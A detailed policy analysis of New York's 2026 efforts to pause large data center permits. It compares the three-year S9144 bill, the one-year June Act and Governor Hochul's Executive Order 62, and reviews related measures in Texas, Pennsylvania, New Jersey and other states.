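Brown (2026) reported in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* that Hochul's July order was the first statewide pause of any kind on large data centers. AI advocates worried that it would encourage other Democrats to add restrictions, as Long and Webb (2026) reported the next day in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, but the next governor to order a halt was a Republican.

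On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection. Approvals would stop until the audits were done (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Requests already far exceeded what the grid could supply.

The Texas order applies to grid connections and New York's applies to environmental permits, so developers have different ways around them. A Texas developer who builds a gas plant on site may not need the grid. In New York, the same plant would need an air permit from DEC, which Hochul told to stop issuing data center permits.

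It is unclear how much the Texas audits will slow construction. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout it* that, eleven days after the order, industry leaders were praising it, but policy experts were doubtful because the state had released few details. Developers with firm plans could even benefit if the audits removed speculative projects ahead of them in the queue.

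Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, set conditions for data centers rather than imposing a moratorium. His order of 18 August covers data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. To get the faster of two permit tracks, a developer must pay the full capital cost of the power plants and lines its site needs, sign a community benefit agreement, conserve water and use a rising share of clean power. The state reviews these projects at the same time as the local government, but will not begin reviewing the others until they have every local approval.

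On either track, Pennsylvania issues no permit until the local government has approved the project. McGuireWoods concludes that this gives towns a veto and could work as a moratorium where residents oppose data centers. The firm advises developers, so it has reason to stress the risk, but its reading of the order seems right because a town can stop a project by refusing approval, even without a statewide ban.

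Washington and Illinois were still debating data center policy in December. Sundberg (2026) reported in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that Washington Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups still called for a moratorium. Illinois legislators ended their fall session without a deal on the POWER Act, a bill to regulate data centers, but hoped to reach one before the new legislature took office, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Data center inaction*.

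### Ending tax breaks and changing electricity rates

State legislatures were much more willing to impose costs on data centers than to halt their construction. ION Analytics found that by 14 June, 16 states had enacted 30 laws on data centers in 2026, none of which was a moratorium on construction. Ten of the laws mainly aimed to protect households from higher electricity costs.

Legislators also showed less interest in attracting the industry. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11 percent of bills in the 2026 sessions would create or increase incentives for data centers, down from 32 percent in a review of earlier bills.

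A budget law that Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs signed in June stops the state from granting new sales tax breaks to data centers for three years from 1 July 2026. Companies can still build there if they pay the tax. At a 5 percent rate, a data center that buys $1 billion of equipment in a year would pay $50 million in sales tax. Some developers would pay that for a good site and others would go elsewhere, so the pause also tests how much the tax breaks affected where developers chose to build.

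Oregon paused one type of property tax break for a year. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, announced a two-year halt to new state incentives, and Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio, a Republican, suspended new requests for tax exemptions. A possible 2027 ballot measure in Ohio would ban data centers that need 25 MW or more.

Oklahoma and South Dakota both rejected a moratorium and then passed rate laws. Oklahoma's law requires utilities to put customers with a peak demand of 75 MW or more under separate rates and contracts of at least ten years. South Dakota's SB 135, which also protects local control, sets its threshold at 10 MW and makes data centers cover the costs they leave behind if they close or use much less power. Both laws address one of the main complaints behind the failed moratoriums but do little about noise or land.

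Before raising rates, a utility in Tennessee must publish a written finding that data centers did not cause the increase. This could be hard to do honestly, since researchers with detailed models still disagree about how much data centers add to bills.

New Jersey's A796, enacted in July 2026, creates a separate rate class for large users and lets a data center lower its capacity payments by funding energy efficiency or storage for other customers. Suppose a data center is responsible for 100 MW of capacity at $325 per megawatt per day, the latest price in PJM, which includes New Jersey:

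100 MW × $325 × 365 days = $11.9 million a year

If it pays for batteries and insulation that cut other customers' peak demand by 20 MW, and the state credits the full amount, it would owe for only 80 MW and save about $2.4 million a year. Other customers would gain too, because the region would need less capacity. The benefit depends on measuring the reduction accurately, which is hard for insulation because nobody can observe how much power a house would have used without it.

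New York could adopt a similar rule for its own capacity market without pausing permits.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. The act would stop construction of new data centers nationwide until the government had studied their environmental and economic effects.

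A national pause would address one of the main objections to S9144, that developers would build in another state instead. But they could still build abroad, and the pause would also override towns that want the projects, as Jay did.

Neither version has become law. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), has advanced further, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved it on 21 July. It would add protections for other electricity customers to federal law and require large data centers to report information about their operations.

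## June 2026: the legislature passes a one-year pause instead

On 4 June 2026 both houses passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop DEC from approving large data centers for one year. The freeze would end then whether or not any agency had finished its work, whereas S9144 would have kept permits frozen until DEC and the PSC had finished their new rules.

### How three years became one

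The state budget was months late, which left legislators about a week for everything else. Kelles, the Assembly sponsor of the three-year moratorium, wrote in an August newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that legislators merged five data center bills, including hers, to make the most of that week. Gonzalez introduced the combined bill in the Senate late on Monday, 1 June. Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Energy Committee, sponsored it in the Assembly, and it passed three days later.

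Most of the negotiation was private. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie described the result to King as "more of an omnibus bill" and a compromise with advocates who wanted three years. He said the two houses had also talked to "many other stakeholders". Lawmakers had discussed the proposal with Hochul's office, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026).

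On the Senate floor, Gonzalez said the sponsors had cut the pause from three years to one in response to "the pushback that we were hearing" (New York State Senate, *The Stenographic Record*, 2026). She added that Senate leaders had been in touch with Gary LaBarbera, the president of the building trades council, and that the bill's labor standards reflected what the unions had asked for. The council opposed the bill anyway. *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium* (Dalban, 2026) reported that Ed Nadeau, who leads the state's pipe trades union, objected only to the freeze.

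The advocates had not asked for a shorter pause. On the day Gonzalez introduced the one-year bill, Food & Water Watch was still promoting the three-year bill in *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

The sponsors' lists of merged bills differ. Kelles lists five Assembly bills, while the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill to Address Sustainability, Energy* (2026) lists six Senate bills. Both lists include the moratorium and the Accountability of Costs for Data Centers Act, which dealt with electricity rates. Kelles also credits a bill by Assemblymember Yudelka Tapia for the section on community benefits. Gonzalez's list includes a bill by Senator Rachel May on modernizing the grid, but the final text contains little on that subject.

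S9144 never came to a vote. It will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December 2026, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The June Act is S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly. The New York State Senate's press release on its passage, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), misprints the Senate number as S.10462 in its first paragraph but gives it correctly later. On 4 June the Senate substituted the Assembly's identical bill for its own, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, so A11560 is the bill that goes to the governor.

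### What changed from S9144

The table compares the amended three-year bill with the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026).

| | S9144A | The June Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold for the pause | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals stopped | All state and local | DEC only |
| Projects under construction | No further permits | Exempt |
| Length of the pause | At least three years and 90 days, with no maximum | One year |
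| What ends the pause | DEC's regulations and the PSC's orders | The date |
| DEC's final study | No sooner than 18 months | No later than 18 months |
| DEC regulations | Required | DEC only recommends them |
| PSC report on rates | Due within 18 months | Dropped |
| Making data centers pay their costs | PSC orders, after at least three years | Separate rate classes by 1 June 2030 |
| Renewable power | DEC would set a minimum | One-third from 2030, rising to 90 percent in 2040 |
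| Local hearings, water rates, community benefits, labor standards | None | New |

The June Act also has no findings, so it omits S9144's mistaken figures on water and electronic waste. In her press release of 5 June, Gonzalez counted the queue more carefully than she had in May, putting it at 28 large data centers requesting 9,682 MW. At full load they would use about 1.6 times as much electricity as all New York households. In her August newsletter, Kelles still described the entire queue of more than 12 GW as data centers and repeated that it was almost double household use.

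### Which approvals would stop

DEC could not issue any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Towns could still approve site plans and issue building permits, and local development agencies could still grant tax breaks. Gonzalez confirmed both points in the Senate debate.

Most projects of this size, including the one in Massena, would have to wait anyway, because they need DEC air permits for their backup generators. A data center that used batteries for backup and drew little water might need far fewer DEC permits, so the pause would affect it less.

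The definition of a data center is narrower than S9144's in three ways:

- It leaves out facilities that a public research institution controls and uses for research. A state university could build a large supercomputer during the pause, but a private university could not get DEC permits for one.
- It combines buildings under common control only if they are "at the same site". S9144 also counted adjacent and connected sites, so a developer might now try to split a campus into neighboring parcels.
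- It covers only facilities that use or have requested electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, or have caused one of them expense. A site would need its own supply of all three to escape this way, so few could.

DEC could still renew or modify existing permits. The pause also exempts any large data center "commencing construction on or before the effective date", which solves the problem of half-built sites that DLA Piper had found in S9144. But the Act does not say whether construction commences with clearing land, pouring a foundation or something in between. The Act takes effect when the governor signs it, so developers would have until that day to start work.

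### A pause that ends on a fixed date

The one-year pause would also start on the day the governor signs the bill, not on 4 June. If she had signed on 1 July 2026, the date used earlier to work out S9144's schedule, DEC could have resumed issuing permits on 1 July 2027, more than two years before the earliest date possible under S9144. If she signed on 31 December 2026, it could resume on 31 December 2027.

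In both cases DEC's study is due six months after the pause ends. The public must have at least 120 days to comment on a draft, and DEC must hold hearings in at least five regions. DEC could publish the draft on the day permits resumed and still finish the final version on time.

The legislature fixed one of S9144's flaws. It changed DEC's deadline from "no sooner than" 18 months to "no later than", so a court could tell whether DEC was late. But DEC missed the deadline in the 2022 cryptocurrency mining law by years, and this pause, like that one, can expire before the study is finished.

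Gonzalez told the Senate that one year would "allow us to do our jobs as legislators" and that the study would inform their plan. But if the bill were signed at the end of 2026, the study would not be due until the end of June 2028, after the regular session has usually ended. Legislators who waited for it might not act until 2029, and by then DEC could have been approving data centers for a year.

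Senator Mario Mattera, a Long Island Republican, asked Gonzalez whether she would seek another moratorium when this one ended. She said she could not know what would be needed before seeing the study's results. But legislators who wanted to extend the pause without a gap would have to vote before the study was due.

The one-year pause gives developers an end date they can put in a loan application, which S9144 did not, but it drops S9144's guarantee that rules will come before construction. The study would produce only recommendations, so new limits on noise or water use would need a further decision by DEC or the legislature.

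### What DEC would study

The study covers most of the same subjects as S9144, including water, farmland, pollution, noise and electronic waste. It adds the tax breaks and other public money that data centers receive, and any discounts on their electricity. DEC would also examine whether developers are reusing previously developed public land. The information on subsidies could help settle the argument over cost per job at sites like STAMP, although the Act does not require DEC to count the jobs.

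The June Act's list omits the effects on electricity bills, transmission and reliability, all of which S9144 listed. According to Kelles's newsletter, the study will cover reliability and the need for new power plants. DEC could include both, because the list is only a minimum, but the Act does not require it to.

DEC may also struggle to get data. Dalban reported that existing data centers would have to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions for the study, but the text requires DEC to report each site's emissions without requiring operators to supply the figures. Gonzalez said in the debate that the state did not have a list of all its data centers. That is a good reason for a study, and also a reason to give DEC the power to require information from operators.

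### Local hearings

After the pause, DEC could not approve a large data center until the developer had held at least one in-person hearing in a community where it planned to build. The hearing would have to take place at least three months before the approval. The developer would pay for it, including DEC's and DPS's costs.

Residents would get at least 30 days' notice detailing the project's energy and water use and every state and local incentive the developer had received or applied for. Residents in Lansing and Genesee County had complained of learning this kind of information late or from plans that were changing.

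A developer could hold the hearing during the pause and be ready for a permit as soon as it ends. The hearing rule could delay projects already under construction, because their exemption appears only in the section on the moratorium. If such a project still needed a DEC permit when the Act took effect, its developer might first have to hold a hearing and wait three months.

### Electricity and water rates

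The PSC would require utilities to put large data centers in a separate rate class. The data centers in that class would pay the full cost of serving them, including new equipment and the utility's profit on it. A similar rule would apply to water, which S9144 did not cover.

The PSC would also have to charge large data centers for increases in "commodity prices" that they cause after the Act takes effect, and update the charge every year. This provision keeps S9144's most ambitious economic idea, and the charge would still be difficult to calculate.

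The PSC could not approve a utility's next rate change unless the change included the new class. Utilities would have until 1 June 2030 to put the classes fully into effect, although Gonzalez told the Senate that companies would be "shouldering the costs of buildout" by the end of the year-long pause. A data center could therefore open after the pause and pay ordinary rates for a time before moving into the new class, which is not limited to new sites.

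A separate class is weaker protection against stranded costs. If a utility spends $50 million on equipment for the only large data center in its territory and the company closes the site after five years, no one is left in the class to pay the remaining cost. The Act permits but does not require regulators to demand a bond or letter of credit against this risk.

The amended S9144 had extended its cost rules to the Long Island Power Authority and the New York Power Authority. The June Act's rate section names only utility companies and municipalities. The Act would require the Long Island Power Authority to create a community benefits program, but does not clearly require it to create a rate class.

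### Duties for existing data centers

The pause covers only new sites, but much of the rest of the Act applies to data centers already running. Smaller data centers would also have duties.

| Peak demand | What would apply | Existing sites? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW or more | Energy efficiency goals | Yes |
| 5 MW or more | Minimum shares of renewable electricity | Yes |
| 5 MW or more | Labor standards for construction | Only when they expand |
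| 20 MW or more | Separate electricity, gas and water rates | Yes |
| 20 MW or more | Payments for community benefits | Only if they add at least 20 MW |

The state's energy research authority would set the efficiency goals within a year, together with the PSC, NYISO and the state's climate council. Existing data centers would have two years to comply. The goals start at 1 MW in the text, as Gonzalez told the Senate, although her press releases give the threshold as 5 MW. A company with a modest server building could therefore have to change its equipment, even though the law is aimed at hyperscale sites. The section sets no penalty for missing the goals.

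The renewable requirement is more exact. Each data center would have to show, through an independent check every year, that it obtained at least one-third of its electricity from renewable sources in 2030–34, two-thirds in 2035–39 and 90 percent from 2040. A 20 MW site running at full load uses 175,200 MWh a year, so it would need:

- 58,400 MWh of renewable power a year from 2030
- 116,800 MWh from 2035
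- 157,680 MWh from 2040

The first step is well below the state's 70 percent target for 2030. The Act also does not require the power to come from new projects. A data center could apparently contract with an old hydroelectric plant and take its power from other customers, a problem similar to the one in S9144's Finding 5. A separate clause requires data centers to generate as much renewable power on site as feasible, but a wind or solar farm large enough for a 300 MW data center would rarely fit beside it.

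### Community benefits and labor standards

Developers of new large data centers would pay for improvements in their host towns. These could include heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents, and broadband or drinking water systems for the whole town. The Act sets no amount. The PSC would begin a proceeding within 90 days to decide how much each developer owed, and would give priority to poorer households.

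Measures to reduce the data center's own noise and pollution also count as "community infrastructure". A developer might claim credit for a sound barrier it would have needed anyway, unless the PSC prevented it. The water rule is stricter and requires developers to pay for whatever is needed to "fully prevent" harm to local supplies and wastewater systems.

For construction at sites of 5 MW or more, developers would have to pay the prevailing wage, the rate the state sets for public works, unless they had signed a labor agreement with the building trades. They would also have to use apprentices and American iron and steel. Gonzalez argued that rejecting the bill would let projects go ahead without any of these standards.

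### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill 102–39 and the Senate passed it 44–16, according to Newsday. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the same totals, while TechInformed puts the Senate vote at 43–17.

Newsday described the votes as largely along party lines, though at least three Republican senators must have voted yes, since Democrats hold 41 of the Senate's 63 seats. PolicyRisk's *Enacts the responsible data center development act* lists a Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., among the Assembly cosponsors. Both totals were two votes above the two-thirds needed to override a veto (42 in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly).

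### The arguments on the floor

Barrett opened the Assembly debate by saying that constituents were worried and confused about data centers. She called the bill "timely and common sense" (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Republicans answered that jobs and tax revenue would go to other states.

Assemblyman Phil Palmesano, a Republican, criticized the energy rules rather than the pause. The New York Post (2026) quoted him as saying that if the state told data centers they could not use natural gas, "they're not going to come here, period". The Act does not ban gas. It sets no renewable minimum before 2030, and even in 2040 it would let a data center get a tenth of its electricity from other sources. Palmesano made a sounder point when he said that New York had never asked the chipmaker Micron to run its planned factory on renewable power alone.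 The Act's definition of a data center also excludes manufacturing.

In the Senate, Mattera said the bill "supersedes all local laws". The text does not support that claim, since towns would keep their power to approve or reject a data center. However, a town's approval could have little effect without DEC's permits. Senator May, a Syracuse Democrat, argued that local boards needed the state's help. In *Senator May Votes for a One-Year Statewide Moratorium on New Data Centers*, she pointed to a 300 MW proposal in Lysander, which had adopted its own six-month moratorium. Oneonta had passed a 12-month moratorium in May, after a company sought to rezone more than 150 acres of farmland.

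Gonzalez also argued that developers would still want to build in New York after a year, because AI services respond faster when the computers are close to their users. But she had just told the chamber that most ChatGPT answers come from a data center in Virginia. If companies already serve New Yorkers from there, speed alone may not persuade them to build in New York.

Senator Pamela Helming, a Republican from the Finger Lakes, asked whether several agencies could realistically gather the data, hold the hearings and publish the results in 12 months. Gonzalez replied that they had 18 months, which she thought was enough because many of the agencies did similar work every day.

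The building trades tried to block the bill at the last minute, and business groups continued to oppose it after it passed. The Business Council called the bill's mandates "expansive and unworkable", Dalban reported. Only a veto could now stop the Act. Hochul had said the day before the vote that she would consider the one-year pause knowing that "the status quo can't continue", but she did not say whether she would sign it.

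## July 2026: the governor orders a narrower pause

On 14 July 2026, forty days after the legislature passed the June Act, Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order took effect immediately and required DEC to stop processing certain permit applications for data centers of 50 MW or more until DPS finished a statewide environmental study. Hochul left the June Act unsigned while her office negotiated with its sponsors.

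### Which data centers the order covers

The order covers a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or contiguous sites, that "can consume" 50 MW or more and provides computing services around the clock, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). As in S9144, the threshold applies to the power a site could use, not its average use. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A university could therefore get DEC permits for a 60 MW supercomputer, a project S9144 would probably have stopped.

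S9144 counted neighboring buildings as one data center only if they shared an owner or operator. Davis Polk's account of the order mentions no such condition, so two separately owned and operated 30 MW buildings on adjoining lots might count as one 60 MW data center under the order.

Hughes and Chayes (2026) reported in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* that the 50 MW threshold captures most of the data center proposals in NYISO's queue. But the queue leaves out smaller projects on local lines, so it does not show how many sites between 20 and 50 MW the order misses. Developers can also design around the threshold, and Davis Polk advises clients to consider doing so. A company planning 180 MW could build four 45 MW sites in different towns, though S9144 and the June Act would have stopped all four.

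### Which permits stop

The order applies only to discretionary DEC permits, which officials can refuse or make conditional after weighing a project's effects. DEC can still grant "ministerial" approvals, which it gives to anyone who meets fixed criteria. Davis Polk's examples include registrations and coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. A general permit covers a whole type of activity, and developers who accept its terms can use it.

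It may be hard to tell in practice which permits the order stops. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists stormwater permits among those it may stop, but builders can often get stormwater coverage through a general permit.

DEC must hold every covered application that it had not declared complete before the order, as well as any filed afterward. It can keep working on those it had already declared complete. A project's application could not have qualified as complete by 14 July unless the project had a negative declaration or an accepted draft impact statement.

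The June Act exempts projects that have started construction. The order does not, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) points out. If a developer had poured the foundations but its air permit application was incomplete, the Act would exempt the project, while the order would pause the permit application. The order is therefore stricter on partly built sites, though it is narrower in most other ways.

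DEC may also require applicants to state in writing whether their project is a data center before their application is declared complete, according to Kosek and Lee's *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026). This makes it harder to get a permit for a data center by describing it only as a warehouse. Kosek and Lee read the order as not affecting permit renewals for projects already under construction, but they advise developers to confirm this with DEC.

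Towns can still approve site plans and issue building permits. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the order temporarily bars SEQRA reviews of individual data centers. That is probably right for reviews led by DEC, but less clear for those led by a town or a county agency, as at STAMP, because the order does not restrict local approvals.

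### Whether the pause ends after a year

The order sets no end date, and the pause lasts until DPS submits a final GEIS and the accompanying findings. Hochul's press release, carried in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of "up to one year".

Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) pointed out the mismatch on the day of the signing, and Davis Wright Tremaine and Foley & Lardner also found no deadline. Kosek and Lee write that the final GEIS is due within 12 months, but they also call the one-year figure a target. They may have confused the GEIS with a separate DEC report on water, which has a 12-month deadline.

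A press release does not bind DPS, so if the study takes two years, the pause will last two years unless the governor changes the order. DEC took about 30 months after the 2022 mining law took effect to publish even a draft of its cryptocurrency study. At that pace, DPS would publish its draft in January 2029. DPS has a head start on electricity because the PSC had already opened a proceeding on large loads, which requires a technical conference by the end of 2026 and a staff white paper by 12 February 2027. DPS will not learn much about noise or water from either.

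The pause cannot expire before the study is ready, so a delayed study could prolong it. In this respect the order resembles S9144 more than the June Act. The study is also a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), as in the original S9144, while the amended S9144 and the June Act both called for a report that would not by itself shorten later reviews.

### Host communities, grid costs, water and taxes

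The order gave Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, 60 days to publish a Community Investment Framework to guide towns negotiating with developers over payments, local hiring and public works. The agency's outline suggests a contribution of $1 million per megawatt, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). That would be $500 million for Stream's 500 MW project at STAMP, compared with the $285.8 million Stream plans to pay the county, town and schools over 30 years.

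A town cannot force a developer to pay the suggested amount, and a town that badly wants a project may settle for less. The June Act would make contributions compulsory but let the PSC set the amount.

DPS must also consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. Through it, data centers might have to prepay for grid improvements, help buy clean energy and contribute to an insurance pool against canceled projects. A statewide pool could protect customers from stranded costs better than the June Act's separate rate class, because it would spread the loss from a closed site among developers.

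The order requires DPS only to consider the fund. Hughes and Chayes reported that Hochul went further at the signing, saying data centers would have to generate their own energy or pay a premium for grid power. The PSC would have to impose such a charge through its own proceeding.

The remaining directions concern connections and water:

- **Connections:** DPS must form a working group within 60 days on how data centers connect to the grid. The group will apply the principle that whoever benefits from an upgrade should pay for it, and it will also consider the cost of having enough power plants.
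- **Transmission studies:** DPS must bring together the companies that own transmission lines to check whether their studies of large loads are good enough, and report within 90 days.
- **Water:** DEC has 12 months to report on whether its rules for large water withdrawals need to change.

Hochul also said she would seek a law to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. She cannot do this by order, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the proposal in the 2027 session. The repeal could matter more to some developers than a year's delay. Stream wanted $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026), and these made up nearly all of the tax breaks it sought.

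### The three pauses compared

| | S9144 | The June Act | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Permits covered | All new state and local permits | DEC approvals, except renewals and modifications | Discretionary DEC permits |
| Pending applications | Stopped | Stopped, unless construction has started | Held, unless DEC had declared them complete |
| Length | At least three years and 90 days, with no maximum | One year from signing | No end date; the governor says up to one year |
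| Condition for lifting | DEC's regulations and the PSC's orders, plus 90 days | The date | DPS's final GEIS and findings |
| Who does the study | DEC, with a separate PSC report on rates | DEC | DPS |
| Legal force | None: neither house voted on it | None unless the governor signs it | In force since 14 July 2026 |
| How to reverse it | A new law | Expires by itself; a new law could end it sooner | The governor can revoke it alone |

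A later governor could cancel the order without the legislature's approval. This mattered in an election year because Hochul's Republican opponent was against a statewide moratorium.

An order is also easier to challenge in court. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether a governor can suspend permit processing this way, and whether the order amounts to a new regulation issued without the required procedure. The June Act would largely avoid both questions because the legislature can change permit law directly. Some developers might also claim "vested rights", a legal protection for people who have already invested heavily under the old rules.

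### A 30 MW and a 180 MW project under each

Suppose one company plans a 30 MW commercial data center and another plans a 180 MW one. Neither has started construction, and each had an incomplete application for a DEC air permit on 14 July 2026.

| | 30 MW project | 180 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| S9144 | No state or local permits for at least three years and 90 days | The same |
| The June Act | No DEC permit for a year after signing; the town can still approve the site plan | The same |
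| Executive Order 62 | DEC handles the application as usual | DEC holds the application until DPS finishes the GEIS; the town can still approve the site plan |

At full load, the smaller site would use as much electricity as about 38,000 average New York homes, and the larger one as much as about 230,000. The order lets the 30 MW project proceed, but if Hochul signs the June Act before DEC issues the project's permit and before construction starts, DEC would have to stop work on the permit.

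If DEC had declared the 180 MW project's application complete on 13 July, the order would not affect it, but the June Act still could. If the company had instead started building with an incomplete application, the order would stop its DEC permit, but the June Act would not. S9144 would block further permits in both cases.

Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* warns that uncertainty about what the GEIS will require could also make it harder for the larger project to get local approvals during the pause.

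### Why Hochul used an order

Hochul's staff said an order was the fastest way to act. They told Axios that the legislature's bill raised complicated questions that needed more negotiation (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) reported that her office also pointed to a growing "patchwork" of local moratoriums.

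Speed explains only part of the decision, because the bill's one-year pause would also have started on 14 July if Hochul had called for the bill and signed it that day. The order let her begin a pause without accepting the bill's electricity rates, renewable power requirements or labor standards. Foley & Lardner reports that lawyers compared the order with her use of executive action in 2024 to change New York's congestion pricing program.

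Hochul had also changed her mind, having called data centers a local decision a few weeks earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* links the shift to the bill's overwhelming support among Democratic legislators. Bryan Paz-Hernandez of No Kings Collective Albany, an activist group that wanted the bill signed, gave another explanation, saying the order would "upset fewer actors", according to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026).

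Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, stood beside Hochul at the order's signing in Brooklyn and told Axios that she was "really supportive" of it and had worked on it with the governor's office. She expected the talks on her bill to include clearer guidelines for public hearings. Assembly Speaker Heastie said his exchanges with Hochul did not suggest that she was looking to veto the bill, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

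### What supporters of the bill said

Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, called the order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed a pause that lasts until the review is complete. She then listed what the June Act would add:

- a lower threshold, because sites below 50 MW can still have significant effects
- a broader study that also covers electronic waste, farmland and public health
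- a separate rate class, so that data centers pay for the electricity, drinking water and wastewater costs they cause
- required investment in host communities, and standards for sustainability and labor

Her list is accurate, but it omits the order's stricter treatment of half-built projects.

Environmental groups mostly took her view. Earthjustice (2026) welcomed the order and said it would keep pressing Hochul to sign the Act. Public Citizen's *New York Governor Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Omits Stronger Climate Provisions* criticized the order for having no rule like the Act's requirement of 90 percent renewable power by 2040. Eric Wood of NYPIRG placed the order halfway between "the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents", according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation*.

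Mitch Jones, policy director of Food & Water Watch, told Inside Climate News that he hoped the state would extend the pause to nearly the three years the group had originally proposed. Cole Jermyn, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, was more interested in the regulators' work, since executive orders do not usually set detailed utility policy.

### What opponents said

Business groups again argued that companies would build elsewhere. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the moratorium would send investment and jobs to other states. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, called twelve months "far too long". But her group, whose members include Google and Meta, said it appreciated the governor's approach to energy demand and community impacts.

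New York had a smaller data center industry than some states. The New York–New Jersey market had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited by Inside Climate News. But the developers in NYISO's queue were proposing many times the existing capacity, and the business groups feared losing that possible growth.

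Mark McManus, who leads the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said Hochul was "taking her ball and going home". The framework's support for union wages and labor agreements did not persuade him, since members benefit from those only if construction goes ahead.

Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive and Republican candidate for governor, opposed a statewide moratorium. Newsday reported that he wanted local governments to be free to make deals with technology companies when a project promised enough economic benefit. In his statement on the order, he blamed Hochul for high utility costs and said she "doesn't work with local governments and business leaders". The order leaves towns free to negotiate and approve projects, but a deal does little for a town if DEC cannot issue the permits.

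Ed Ra, the Assembly's Republican leader, was milder. He said he understood the need for a deliberate approach but warned that the state's environmental reviews cause long delays and add costs.

President Trump called the order a "terrible decision" and described the lost taxes and jobs as "LIQUID GOLD". Hochul answered that the goal was to have rules in place, according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). Axios noted that Trump and Hochul agreed that technology companies should pay for the energy they demand.

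### Which projects the order affected

Neither DEC nor the governor's office appears to have published a list of the applications on hold. Inside Climate News counted 39 pending applications for hyperscale data centers, but those are applications to connect to the grid, and some of the projects may not have applied for a DEC permit.

STAMP was probably among the projects on hold, though no official seems to have confirmed it. WAMC reported that the order would "likely" affect the project and that lawyers for Genesee County's development agency were studying the text. The day before the signing, more than 30 legislators and several organizations asked DEC to hold any permits until the project had met environmental and cultural review requirements, King reported. The March 2027 deadline in Plug Power's deal with Stream is also partly meant to allow time for state environmental reviews, according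 to Hydrogen Central. Both suggest that the project still lacked state approvals.

None of the law firms' accounts of the order mentions an exemption for STAMP, although Compute Forecast's December headline calls it an exception to New York's ban. The town can still continue its review, and Stream had already committed more than $21 million to the land deal. The project's opponents did not regard the order as a victory. In November, Global Justice Ecology Project was still asking supporters to write to Hochul demanding that she stop the project permanently.

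The 635 MW proposal in Massena is another likely case, because its 316 diesel generators would almost certainly need a discretionary air permit. The town board voted 3–2 in September against a six-month local moratorium, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). Mohawks United in Safety and Health, a group from nearby Akwesasne, led the opposition. The vote allowed the local review to continue but did not affect the state permits.

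TeraWulf's project in Lansing may need fewer discretionary permits than the one in Massena because it has only six diesel generators and gets its cooling water from the local system. But its planned power line could need a wetlands permit, which the order can stop.

On 20 July Hochul discussed the moratorium with residents and local officials in Tonawanda, where a developer has proposed a $2 billion data center, according to WKBW's *Hochul highlights data center moratorium amid proposal to bring $2B facility* (2026). NYISO's backlog had already put a 300 MW project there on hold, so the order may not have been the main cause of delay. Beam's *‘An important first step’* (2026) reports that residents of the Chautauqua County town of Portland were relieved because a developer had been considering a former golf course there.

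The order does not cover smaller proposals, and Laura Shindell, Food & Water Watch's New York director, pointed out that some of the data centers it excludes had already drawn local opposition.

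## August to December 2026: the state review and the unsigned bill

By early December 2026, DPS had not finished the study that Executive Order 62 requires, and Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the June Act. DEC permits for the largest data centers remain on hold until the study is done.

### The PSC's proceeding on large loads
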